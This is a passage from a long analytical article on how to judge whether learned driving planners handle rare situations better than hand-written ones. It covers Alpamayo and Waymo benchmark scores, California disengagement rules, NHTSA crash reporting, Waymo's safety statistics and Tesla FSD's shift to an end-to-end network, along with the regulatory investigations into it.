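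NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. This figure measures the benefit of the extra training, not of reasoning in words.

A comparison with a model that outputs only a path would be more informative. On its page for *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, NVIDIA claims up to 12% better planning on hard cases than such a model, and 35% fewer departures from the road in simulation. But the page still has an editing note to update the numbers once the 10-billion-parameter model is available, so it is unclear which model they describe.

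A competing developer also tested Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports scores of 0.45 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.37 for the developer's own model, counting only events where the car was at fault. Both scores are far below NVIDIA's figures, so the set-ups probably differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Asking people to judge rare scenes

Waymo's WOD-E2E data set, which uses the strict definition of rarity described earlier, provides a test of competing models that is independent of their developers. It contains 4,021 recorded segments of rare situations, and Waymo hid the human ratings for the test segments from entrants.

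For each segment, a person marks the moment when the driver has to make an important decision. Software generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, then narrows them to about a dozen. Raters choose three and score each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if several problems occur together. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable.

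The test then compares a model's path with the three rated ones, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At 11 metres per second or more, the model gets a rated path's full score if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, or within 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The limits shrink at lower speeds. Outside them, the score becomes

rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the limit, using whichever direction gives the larger result. Suppose a model's path is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 at 3 seconds, and within the limits at 5 seconds. It gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3, for the first moment and 10 for the second, an average of about 8.2. If several rated paths are close, the best result counts.

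This *rater feedback score* allows for more than one good response, and raters can approve of leaving the road when that is the right decision. But no path scores below 4. A path that turns right when all three rated paths turn left gets 4, as does one that closely follows a path rated 1. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how often a model would do something disastrous. The test also has the usual weaknesses of open-loop tests.

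Poutine, a 2025 model that reasons in words, scored 7.99, the highest of the entries Xu and colleagues describe. Two other models that reason in words scored 7.74 and 7.56, while UniPlan, a different type of planner, scored 7.78, so reasoning alone doesn't explain Poutine's lead. Poutine's developers also used the rater score as the reward in reinforcement learning, whereas the model that scored 7.56 was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path.

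Waymo supplied only a much simplified version of EMMA as a baseline, so these results don't show how its robotaxis would score. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, although the leaderboard remains open. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports a score of about 8.30 for a tuned version of Alpamayo 1.5, but on 358 frames outside the official test set, so it isn't directly comparable with Poutine's.

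### Does the reasoning determine the path?

A driving model can write "slowing for the pedestrian" and slow down for some other reason. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested this by replacing two models' explanations with contradictory ones that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths stayed nearly identical as long as the models had the camera images or data on the car's recent movement. In Alpamayo 1.5, one of the two models, the text had no measurable influence on the path under any condition.

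The likely cause is that these models produce the text and the path side by side from the same internal information. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes some designs that work this way and notes that writing out long explanations is too slow for real-time driving. An engineer who reads the explanation after a crash could look for the fault in the wrong place.

Reasoning can still be useful without directly controlling the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently accompany better paths. Gammelli and Pavone then trained a planner to link the two more closely and measured faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% over two other training methods.

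The tuned version of Alpamayo 1.5 provides some evidence that the model's reasoning and its path are not completely disconnected. Its developers adjusted how strongly the reasoning guided the path. The rater score rose from 8.14 at a low fixed setting to 8.21 at a higher one, and to about 8.30 when a controller chose the setting. The gain is small, and it came from changing the link between reasoning and path, so the reasoning may still have no effect on the path in the unmodified model.

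Another possible remedy is to check whether the written reasoning and the planned path agree while the car drives. If the text calls for yielding but the path would have the car speed up, the software could reject the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this check is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as "the van", while the path is only a list of coordinates. A match also wouldn't prove that the reasoning caused the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes a stronger test, in which researchers edit the image to remove an object mentioned in the reasoning and see whether the path changes.

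### Generating scenes that nobody has recorded

All of these designs need rare scenes for training and testing. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D environments. A simulation can begin with a recorded event and continue with generated camera images and lidar readings. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. In these closed-loop tests, engineers can also change the weather or time of day through written prompts and control what other road users do.

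Generated scenes don't remove Koopman's problem of hazards nobody has thought of, because someone still has to think of a hazard, such as the elephant, before generating a scene with it. The scenes may also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect, because engineers have fewer real recordings to compare with rarer scenes.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes Waymo's reply that Genie learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can produce situations that Waymo's fleet has never observed. This helps with the shortage of examples more than with the limits of people's imagination. Waymo also uses software called the Critic to search real driving for bad behaviour, then generates better responses to those events and trains the driving software on those responses. This method doesn't require anyone to imagine the situations in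 advance, but it only covers situations that a car has already encountered.

The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same Foundation Model. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework", and sharing a model brings back some of that risk. If the model can't distinguish a fallen power cable from a shadow, the simulator may draw the cable badly, the car may drive over it, and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Waymo's engineers review the most complex cases and could catch such an error if something flagged it for them.

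## What disengagement and crash reports can show

Simulators and company descriptions can't show how often self-driving software fails on public roads, so outsiders in the United States mostly rely on three records: the testing reports that companies file with California, the crash reports that they file with the federal government, and Waymo's published comparison of itself with human drivers. None of these was designed to compare learned planners with hand-written ones.

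### California's disengagement counts

A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends because the system fails or a person takes over. From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report every year how often safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The companies also reported their mileage and the circumstances of each event. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Claims Journal (2020) called these figures the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, although the companies questioned the figures' value.

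People usually summarise the reports as miles per disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted that Waymo said its figure had improved from 5,600 to 11,000. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the latest data to show that the figure for Nuro, another developer, fell from 2,044 in 2024 (103 disengagements in 210,544 test miles) to 646 in 2025 (244 in 157,561). Waymo reported 3,346,708 test miles for 2025, and the robotaxi company Zoox reported 1,213,646.

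The fall in Nuro's miles per disengagement is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the software got worse. Suppose a company's software disengages once per 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once per 500 miles downtown (the numbers are invented). If the company does a tenth of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, it reports about 3,450 miles per disengagement. If it later does half of its driving downtown, the figure drops to about 950 with no change in the software.

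Companies also decide for themselves what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report points out. If a safety driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles, one company might report it and another might not, because it decides the software would have coped. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will probably have fewer crashes and a worse disengagement figure. The California DMV says the reports aren't meant for comparing companies.

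Disengagements also stop being a meaningful measure when a car has no driver, because nobody on board can take over. Companies didn't have to report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service, so Waymo's figures left out its paid driverless rides, the part of its driving that affects the public most. Companies testing systems below Level 3 didn't have to report them either, however much of the driving the software did.

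### What California changed in 2026

California approved rules in April 2026 that end disengagement reporting. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. According to the DMV, the new rules require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, and expand crash reporting.

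The mileage requirement may be the most useful change. In its February description of the proposed rules, the department asked for mileage from commercial service as well as testing, so that outsiders could calculate rates for driverless fleets. It also asked for reports of immobilised driverless cars, which disengagement counts had not included.

The definition of a system failure could still exclude many edge cases. A company has to report a takeover if a test driver responds to a "malfunction or degradation" that prevents the system from driving reliably. A dead camera clearly qualifies, but a company that interprets "malfunction" narrowly might not report a takeover if every component worked as built and the planner pulled out in front of a lorry. Koopman would call this an edge case because the equipment was working.

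The proposed hard-braking measure might catch some of these events. It applies during testing if a car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. But it covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it leaves out many residential streets.

Police officers can also send a company a notice when they see one of its cars apparently break a traffic law. This began on 1 July 2026, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices could reveal cases where a car fails to follow road conventions without causing a crash, but only if an officer sees them.

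### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named companies with Level 2 systems or automated driving systems (Level 3 and above). These companies must report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed back control just before it.

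The company has five days to report a crash if:

- somebody died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed; or
- a vehicle needed towing, if the car had an automated driving system.

Companies must also send monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems if the expected property damage is more than $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if their car was the only vehicle involved or hit something. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between two other vehicles.

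The $1,000 threshold dates from the 2025 amendment. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind bumps into it, causing $600 of damage and no injuries, the company no longer has to report the crash, even though needless braking is a typical sign of brittleness. NHTSA replies in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that minor collisions rarely gave it anything to act on and that it still receives reports of severe ones. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but the change means that crash totals from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable.

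The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash, as well as scheduled updates that contained no new information. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the new version for doing little about underreporting.

Underreporting is mainly a Level 2 problem. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that many Level 2 cars can't send crash data to their manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data can report more crashes than a competitor simply because it knows about more of them.

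Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Lambert (2026) writes in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85% of Level 2 reports and has withheld the written account in 99.9% of those it filed. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

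Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that researchers need crash accounts to understand how a crash happened. For example, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that unredacted accounts published by NHTSA showed remote operators had been driving in at least two of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. Without those accounts, a reader could easily have counted both crashes as software failures.

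The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, meant to help it find defects by examining individual crashes. A pattern of similar crashes can justify an investigation even if nobody knows the crash rate per mile.

In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes. Some of its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for stopped ones. Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The company said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, but outsiders can't check this from the federal reports.

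### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and combines it with its federal crash reports. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same places. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

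| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be about 85% below the human rate even at the top of its interval. But the intervals don't account for errors in the human benchmark, which is harder to measure than Waymo's rate.

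Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

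The choice of benchmark strongly affects each city's results. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference in human rates is the main reason Waymo reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%). Some city results also rest on very few expected crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none.

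The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in older cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison, but Waymo says nobody has good figures for how far such people drive. Its study with the insurer Swiss Re partly makes this comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers overall. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

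Waymo excludes crashes in which its car made no contact, to keep the comparison consistent with police data, which don't count uninvolved vehicles either. The comparison therefore omits a crash in which a stalled robotaxi leads two other cars to hit each other, even though the federal order may require a report.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation. On Waymo's site, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, praises this openness. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The mileage still comes from Waymo, which is one reason California's new mileage reports should help.

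The comparison is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers in these areas. It doesn't show whether learning made the cars safer than hand-written planning would have, because it compares them only with human drivers.

### How rare failures can hide in a good record

A fleet can have a low injury rate and still keep making the same mistake in rare situations. Suppose its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus once per million miles, and one in 1,000 of these passes injures somebody (both rates are invented). Over 271 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 271 school buses, which would give parents good reason to worry. But these passes would cause only about 0.27 injury crashes on average. Added to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, that would raise the injury rate by about 0.15%, too little to notice.

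The injury rate mostly measures common types of crash. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would be expected to have 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. This category accounts for nearly half of the total reduction in injury crashes. Eliminating drunk driving and phone use at the wheel can prevent many ordinary crashes, even if the software isn't good at handling unusual situations.

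Waymo's smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes. It had 88 of these with injuries, against 169 expected, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. The total doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo car was struck from those in which it struck another vehicle. Some drivers who hit a Waymo car from behind may have been careless. Others may have hit one that stopped unnecessarily, which would be a planning failure even if the other driver was legally at fault.

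Other failures, such as holding up a fire engine, don't count toward the injury rate. NHTSA decided in 2026 not to require reports of near-misses, partly because of the burden on companies. To detect a weakness in rare situations, investigators need to know how often cars met each situation and how often they handled it badly, but crash records contain only the cases that ended in a crash. They also don't directly provide the number of event types seen exactly once, which engineers need to estimate how often cars will meet types not yet seen.

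### How much a clean record proves

If a fleet has no events of some kind in N miles, the true rate could still be above zero. At a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λN), as in the earlier formula for unseen situations. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If a system has no failures in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A car that responds correctly to 300 stopped school buses in a row could still get about 1% of them wrong, or about 100 of the next 10,000.

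The same rule shows why deaths are such a difficult test. Take a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to recent US averages. A fleet would have to drive N miles without a death, where

3/N = 1.09/100,000,000, so N ≈ 275 million miles

If self-driving software drove 275 million miles without a death, that would show only that its death rate is probably no higher than the human rate. Showing that its rate is less than half the human rate would take 550 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, it would take about 435 million miles, instead of 275 million, to show that the software's rate is probably no higher than the human rate.

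A fleet could also fail the test even if its true death rate were half the human rate. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none.

The rule can't be applied directly to Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles, although the total looks close to the threshold. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious crashes and doesn't publish a separate rate for them. The national death rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

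Software updates make the problem harder. Koopman warns that each update may invalidate earlier experience, and Waymo's total combines every version it has driven without a person. If a new version had driven 10 million miles without a death, the rule applied to those miles alone would exclude only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate. Evidence from earlier versions makes a rate that high very unlikely, but only if the new version behaves much like the old ones.

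### Which part failed?

Investigators have to trace failures to specific parts of the software to find out whether learning made it less brittle or moved the brittleness elsewhere. They can rarely do this from public crash reports. For example, a Waymo report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV crossed three lanes at a junction and came towards the robotaxi on the wrong side of the road. The robotaxi began slowing to yield, and the SUV hit it head-on.

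Waymo's account describes the robotaxi's movements clearly but doesn't explain its decision. The robotaxi may have had no way to escape. Its network may never have generated a path to the side, or the validation layer may have rejected one. All three explanations fit the account, but they have quite different implications for the design.

Recall notices can be just as hard to interpret. Avride's notice covers software that may change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The cause could be perception missing a vehicle, prediction misjudging its speed, or the planner accepting too small a gap. Even if a company named the faulty component, outsiders often wouldn't know whether it was a neural network or hand-written code.

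A company could avoid some of these difficulties by randomly assigning its old and new planners to similar cars on the same streets in the same weeks, then comparing their failures. The California reports, the federal reports and Waymo's published totals contain no such comparison. Waymo says that splitting its mileage by software version would leave too little data for each version, although this may change as the fleet grows.

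Totals from different dates give little evidence about whether newer software is better. Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 95% at 271 million, but the latest figure is based on only three such crashes, and one more would have lowered it by nearly two percentage points.

A controlled test based on injuries would also take a very long time. Suppose the old software has Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new software halves it. The company would need about 70 million miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If the new software cut the rate by only 20%, the company would need about 530 million miles with each. It could get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking, wrong turns and requests for help, as long as it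 counted them the same way for both versions.

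## Tesla's change from written code to an end-to-end network

Tesla replaced a largely hand-written planner with a learned one in cars its customers already owned. Public records contain no randomised comparison of an old planner with a new one, so this change is the nearest substitute. Tesla sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It is a Level 2 system, so a driver has to watch the road and step in when it goes wrong.

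### From version 11 to version 15

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 in August 2023 by filming a drive around Palo Alto on his phone. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's claim that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 11 had code written specifically for roundabouts. Musk said version 12 had no code for slowing down at speed bumps, leaving room for cyclists or stopping at stop signs. The network had learned to do these things from video of people driving Teslas.

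Version 12 reached customers in early 2024, at first only for city streets. In *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, Hetzner (2025) reports that Tesla kept its hand-written commands on highways until the end of September. So for several months, the same car used a learned planner on city streets and a hand-written one on highways.

Version 14 followed in October 2025, and version 15 began reaching customers on 21 November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Cars with an older Tesla computer, HW3, run a cut-down version 14, and Tesla hasn't said whether they will get version 15.

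Outsiders know much less about the design than about the dates. Musk's 300,000 lines were control code, the part that decides what the car does. Version 11 may well have used networks for most of its perception, as other "rule-based" systems did, so Tesla probably replaced less of FSD than the number suggests. Tesla says that version 15 upgrades every part of an end-to-end network, and that its vision encoder (the layers that process camera images) learned from millions of internet videos. Musk has said that version 15 has about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla hasn't published the parameter count.

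Some hand-written code probably remains. In version 15, the car slows down when it detects a speed camera. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there. A network is unlikely to learn this two-cancellation threshold from recordings of human driving, so it looks like a hand-written rule. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also asks about an update called the "Vision Failsafe Ranker" and a system that detects when the cameras can't see well, but doesn't explain whether either is a network or written code. FSD may therefore be a hybrid in which the network makes most of the driving decisions.

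### Why Tesla gave up separate modules

Elluswamy explained the change in October 2025, first in a conference talk and then in a long post on X. In the post, he concedes that most other developers disagree with Tesla and that modular systems may be easier to build and debug at first. The blog essay *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces the post's opening, where he argues that human values are very hard to write down as code and easier to learn from data.

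Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* describes Elluswamy's example of a car deciding whether to drive around a puddle. Going around may mean crossing the centre line, so a hand-written planner has to weigh that against a penalty for driving through water. The right penalty depends on how deep the water looks, how fast the car is going and whether somebody is standing next to the puddle. Drivers make this trade-off without assigning numbers, and a network can copy them. But the network also copies how much those drivers care about splashing pedestrians, and engineers can't look up that value and change it.

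He also argues that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. For example, if perception passes on only a puddle's outline, the planner can't account for the puddle's depth. This is the same loss of information as in the earlier example of the delivery van's open door, and it is just as hard to confirm from outside that an end-to-end network avoids it.

Tesla can also collect rare events from far more cars than its competitors can. About 2.9 million US vehicles had FSD by October 2025. If each drove 1,000 miles a month (an invented figure), the fleet would cover 2.9 billion miles, and an event that occurs once per 100 million miles would happen about 29 times a month. Tesla would still have to detect those events and save the clips. Musk said during the 2023 drive that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving, which agrees with what Codevilla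 and colleagues found in their simulator.

Simulation is supposed to cover some of the remaining rare situations. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) describes data scale and "neural simulation" as the core of Elluswamy's approach. Such a simulator generates camera images, as Waymo's World Model does, and may draw a rare hazard wrongly for the same reasons.

These arguments for the design are reasonable, but they aren't measurements. Understanding AI reports that Elluswamy told a conference Tesla had used the modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", so the company gave up that advantage when it dropped the approach.

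### Rolling stops and other learned habits

During the 2023 demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted marking and drove on without stopping. Elluswamy said that, in Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Kothari doesn't give Tesla's definition of stopping. The figure depends heavily on that definition, since many drivers would say that a car has stopped if it briefly slows to walking pace.

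If the figure is right, 1,000 recorded encounters with stop signs include about five full stops. A network trained to imitate these drivers will roll through, and its training will count that as correct. Musk said that regulators had insisted on full stops, so Tesla had artificially trained the network to make them. He didn't explain how, but one method is to give full stops more weight in training. Each one would have to count 199 times for full stops to make up half of the weighted examples.

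Extra weight could, however, teach the network to stop for cars instead of for the sign, since people who stop fully may do so mainly because another car is coming. The copycat networks described earlier made a similar mistake when they learned to repeat the driver's last action. A hand-written planner avoids this problem because an engineer can require the car to reach zero speed at the line before proceeding.

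Rolling stops are extremely common, so they aren't edge cases. But a car that makes them at empty junctions, where they do no harm, will also make them in rare situations, such as when a child on a scooter comes out from behind a hedge.

Other reports may involve learned habits too. Two early users of version 15 said their cars had tried to park in a bay reserved for disabled people. A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. A network would learn to do these things if the drivers it copied did them. The cars may instead have missed a sign or had the wrong speed limit stored. Nobody has published evidence that would distinguish these causes.

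### Tesla's claims about rare situations

Tesla claims that version 15 handles "safety critical cases" 25 times better and that the new vision encoder improved the rate of critical interventions by the same factor. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla doesn't share the baseline. Tesla also hasn't defined a critical intervention.

Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, wrote that the improvement is hard to notice on a single drive and shows up only over millions of miles. This is plausible. If the old version needed a critical intervention every 1,000 miles and the new one every 25,000 (both figures are invented), an owner who drives 1,000 miles a month would wait about two years for the next one. Owners therefore can't check the claim from their own driving, and only Tesla has the fleet's records.

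The release notes also list better detection of small animals, debris, chains and potholes, and avoidance of deep standing water. These improvements would support the case for learning if outside testing confirmed them. So far, the outside evidence on version 15 is mostly clips that owners have posted.

Staged tests would be more informative, because testers can repeat the same run with several cars, keeping the obstacle and speed the same. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* mentions tests in Belgium and Denmark in which Teslas had trouble with speed limits and road signs, and one car that drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. The article doesn't give the tests' design or scores, so we can tell that failures occurred but not how often.

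Even a careful staged test needs many runs. If a car avoids an obstacle ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. To learn how the change from written code affected performance, testers would also have to run version 11 on the same course, using a car that still has it.

### NHTSA's investigations

NHTSA has two open defect investigations into how FSD drives and is considering a third, into the robotaxis. The agency is also investigating how Tesla reports its crashes, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*.

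| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Cases | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations, including at rail crossings | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries | Preliminary evaluation |
| Reduced visibility | October 2024 | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, 1 of them fatal | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | about 1,000 | 4 incidents, no crashes | Petition under review |

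The case counts for the two investigations date from October 2025 and March 2026, and NHTSA didn't relate them to mileage.

**Traffic violations.** NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main patterns. In the first, the car drives into a junction against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports about this, and four of the crashes involved injuries. In the second, the car enters a lane for oncoming traffic. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports about this. By December 2025, complaints of all kinds had risen from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the matter among Tesla's unresolved problems with regulators.

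Traffic lights are very common, so if the network sometimes ignores them, the cause isn't a shortage of examples. In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped fully at the red light and then set off. This may be because American drivers often stop at a red light and then legally turn right, so the recordings contain many examples of people setting off on red. The car may instead have misread the light. NHTSA hasn't named a cause.

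Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the place, perhaps the position of the lights, repeatedly caused the software to fail. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but it doesn't describe the fix. Tesla might have retrained the network on examples from the junction, corrected a map or written an exception. Retraining might improve driving at similar junctions elsewhere, while a map correction or an exception would probably help only in Joppa.

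The investigation also covers rail crossings, and in December NHTSA added violations at crossings to its formal definition of the suspected defect. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports one driver's claim that the recent version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active crossing in August 2026 and nearly drove into a train. If the claim is accurate, the problem persisted through at least ten months of updates after the investigation opened.

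**Reduced visibility.** This investigation began with four crashes, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the count to nine. NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and so doesn't warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the warning came just before impact or not at all. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This closely resembles the brittle car's behavior in the earlier example of thickening haze.

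It is much less clear that the end-to-end network is to blame. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers. Tesla had also begun removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, which left FSD with only cameras, and glare and fog affect cameras much more than radar. NHTSA has obtained a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in July 2026 it asked for all related emails, test records and other material. Some of these crashes may therefore be due to the removal of radar, which is unrelated to how the planner works.

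Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to report too few crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that the present stage of the investigation usually comes before a recall but doesn't always lead to one.

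Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. Software engineers normally use this word for something that worked in an earlier version and fails in a later one. NHTSA has asked Tesla to define the term and to provide any comparisons of performance across versions, which could help show whether improvements last.

The third matter, speeding in school zones, is at an earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition that includes three video links. La Opinión reports that the agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

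### Interventions counted by owners

Tesla owners have collected their own figures on a website, TeslaFSDTracker.com, where drivers record how far they go between interventions. Hetzner reports these results for miles per critical intervention:

| | Version 12.5 | Version 13.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 | 724 | 8.5 times |
| City | 21 | 40 | 1.9 times |

The highway figure for version 12.5 combines builds from before and after Tesla replaced its highway code. Hetzner writes that the highway improvement, which Musk called "exponential", is much more gradual if only the later builds are counted. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from replacing written code with a network. This is perhaps the best evidence in Tesla's favour that anyone outside the company has collected. The city figures can't show the effect of this change, because both versions already used the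 network in cities.

The highway evidence is still weak. The drivers are volunteers who know which version they are using, choose their own roads and decide what counts as critical. A driver who trusts the new version may wait out a hesitation that would have made him intervene a year earlier, which raises the miles between interventions even if the software drives no better. Version 13.2 also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, HW4, so the table partly compares two sets of cars.

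Drivers also intervene only when they notice a problem. They are likely to catch the car drifting towards a barrier, but much less likely to record that it passed close to a cyclist they hadn't seen either.

### Robotaxi crashes

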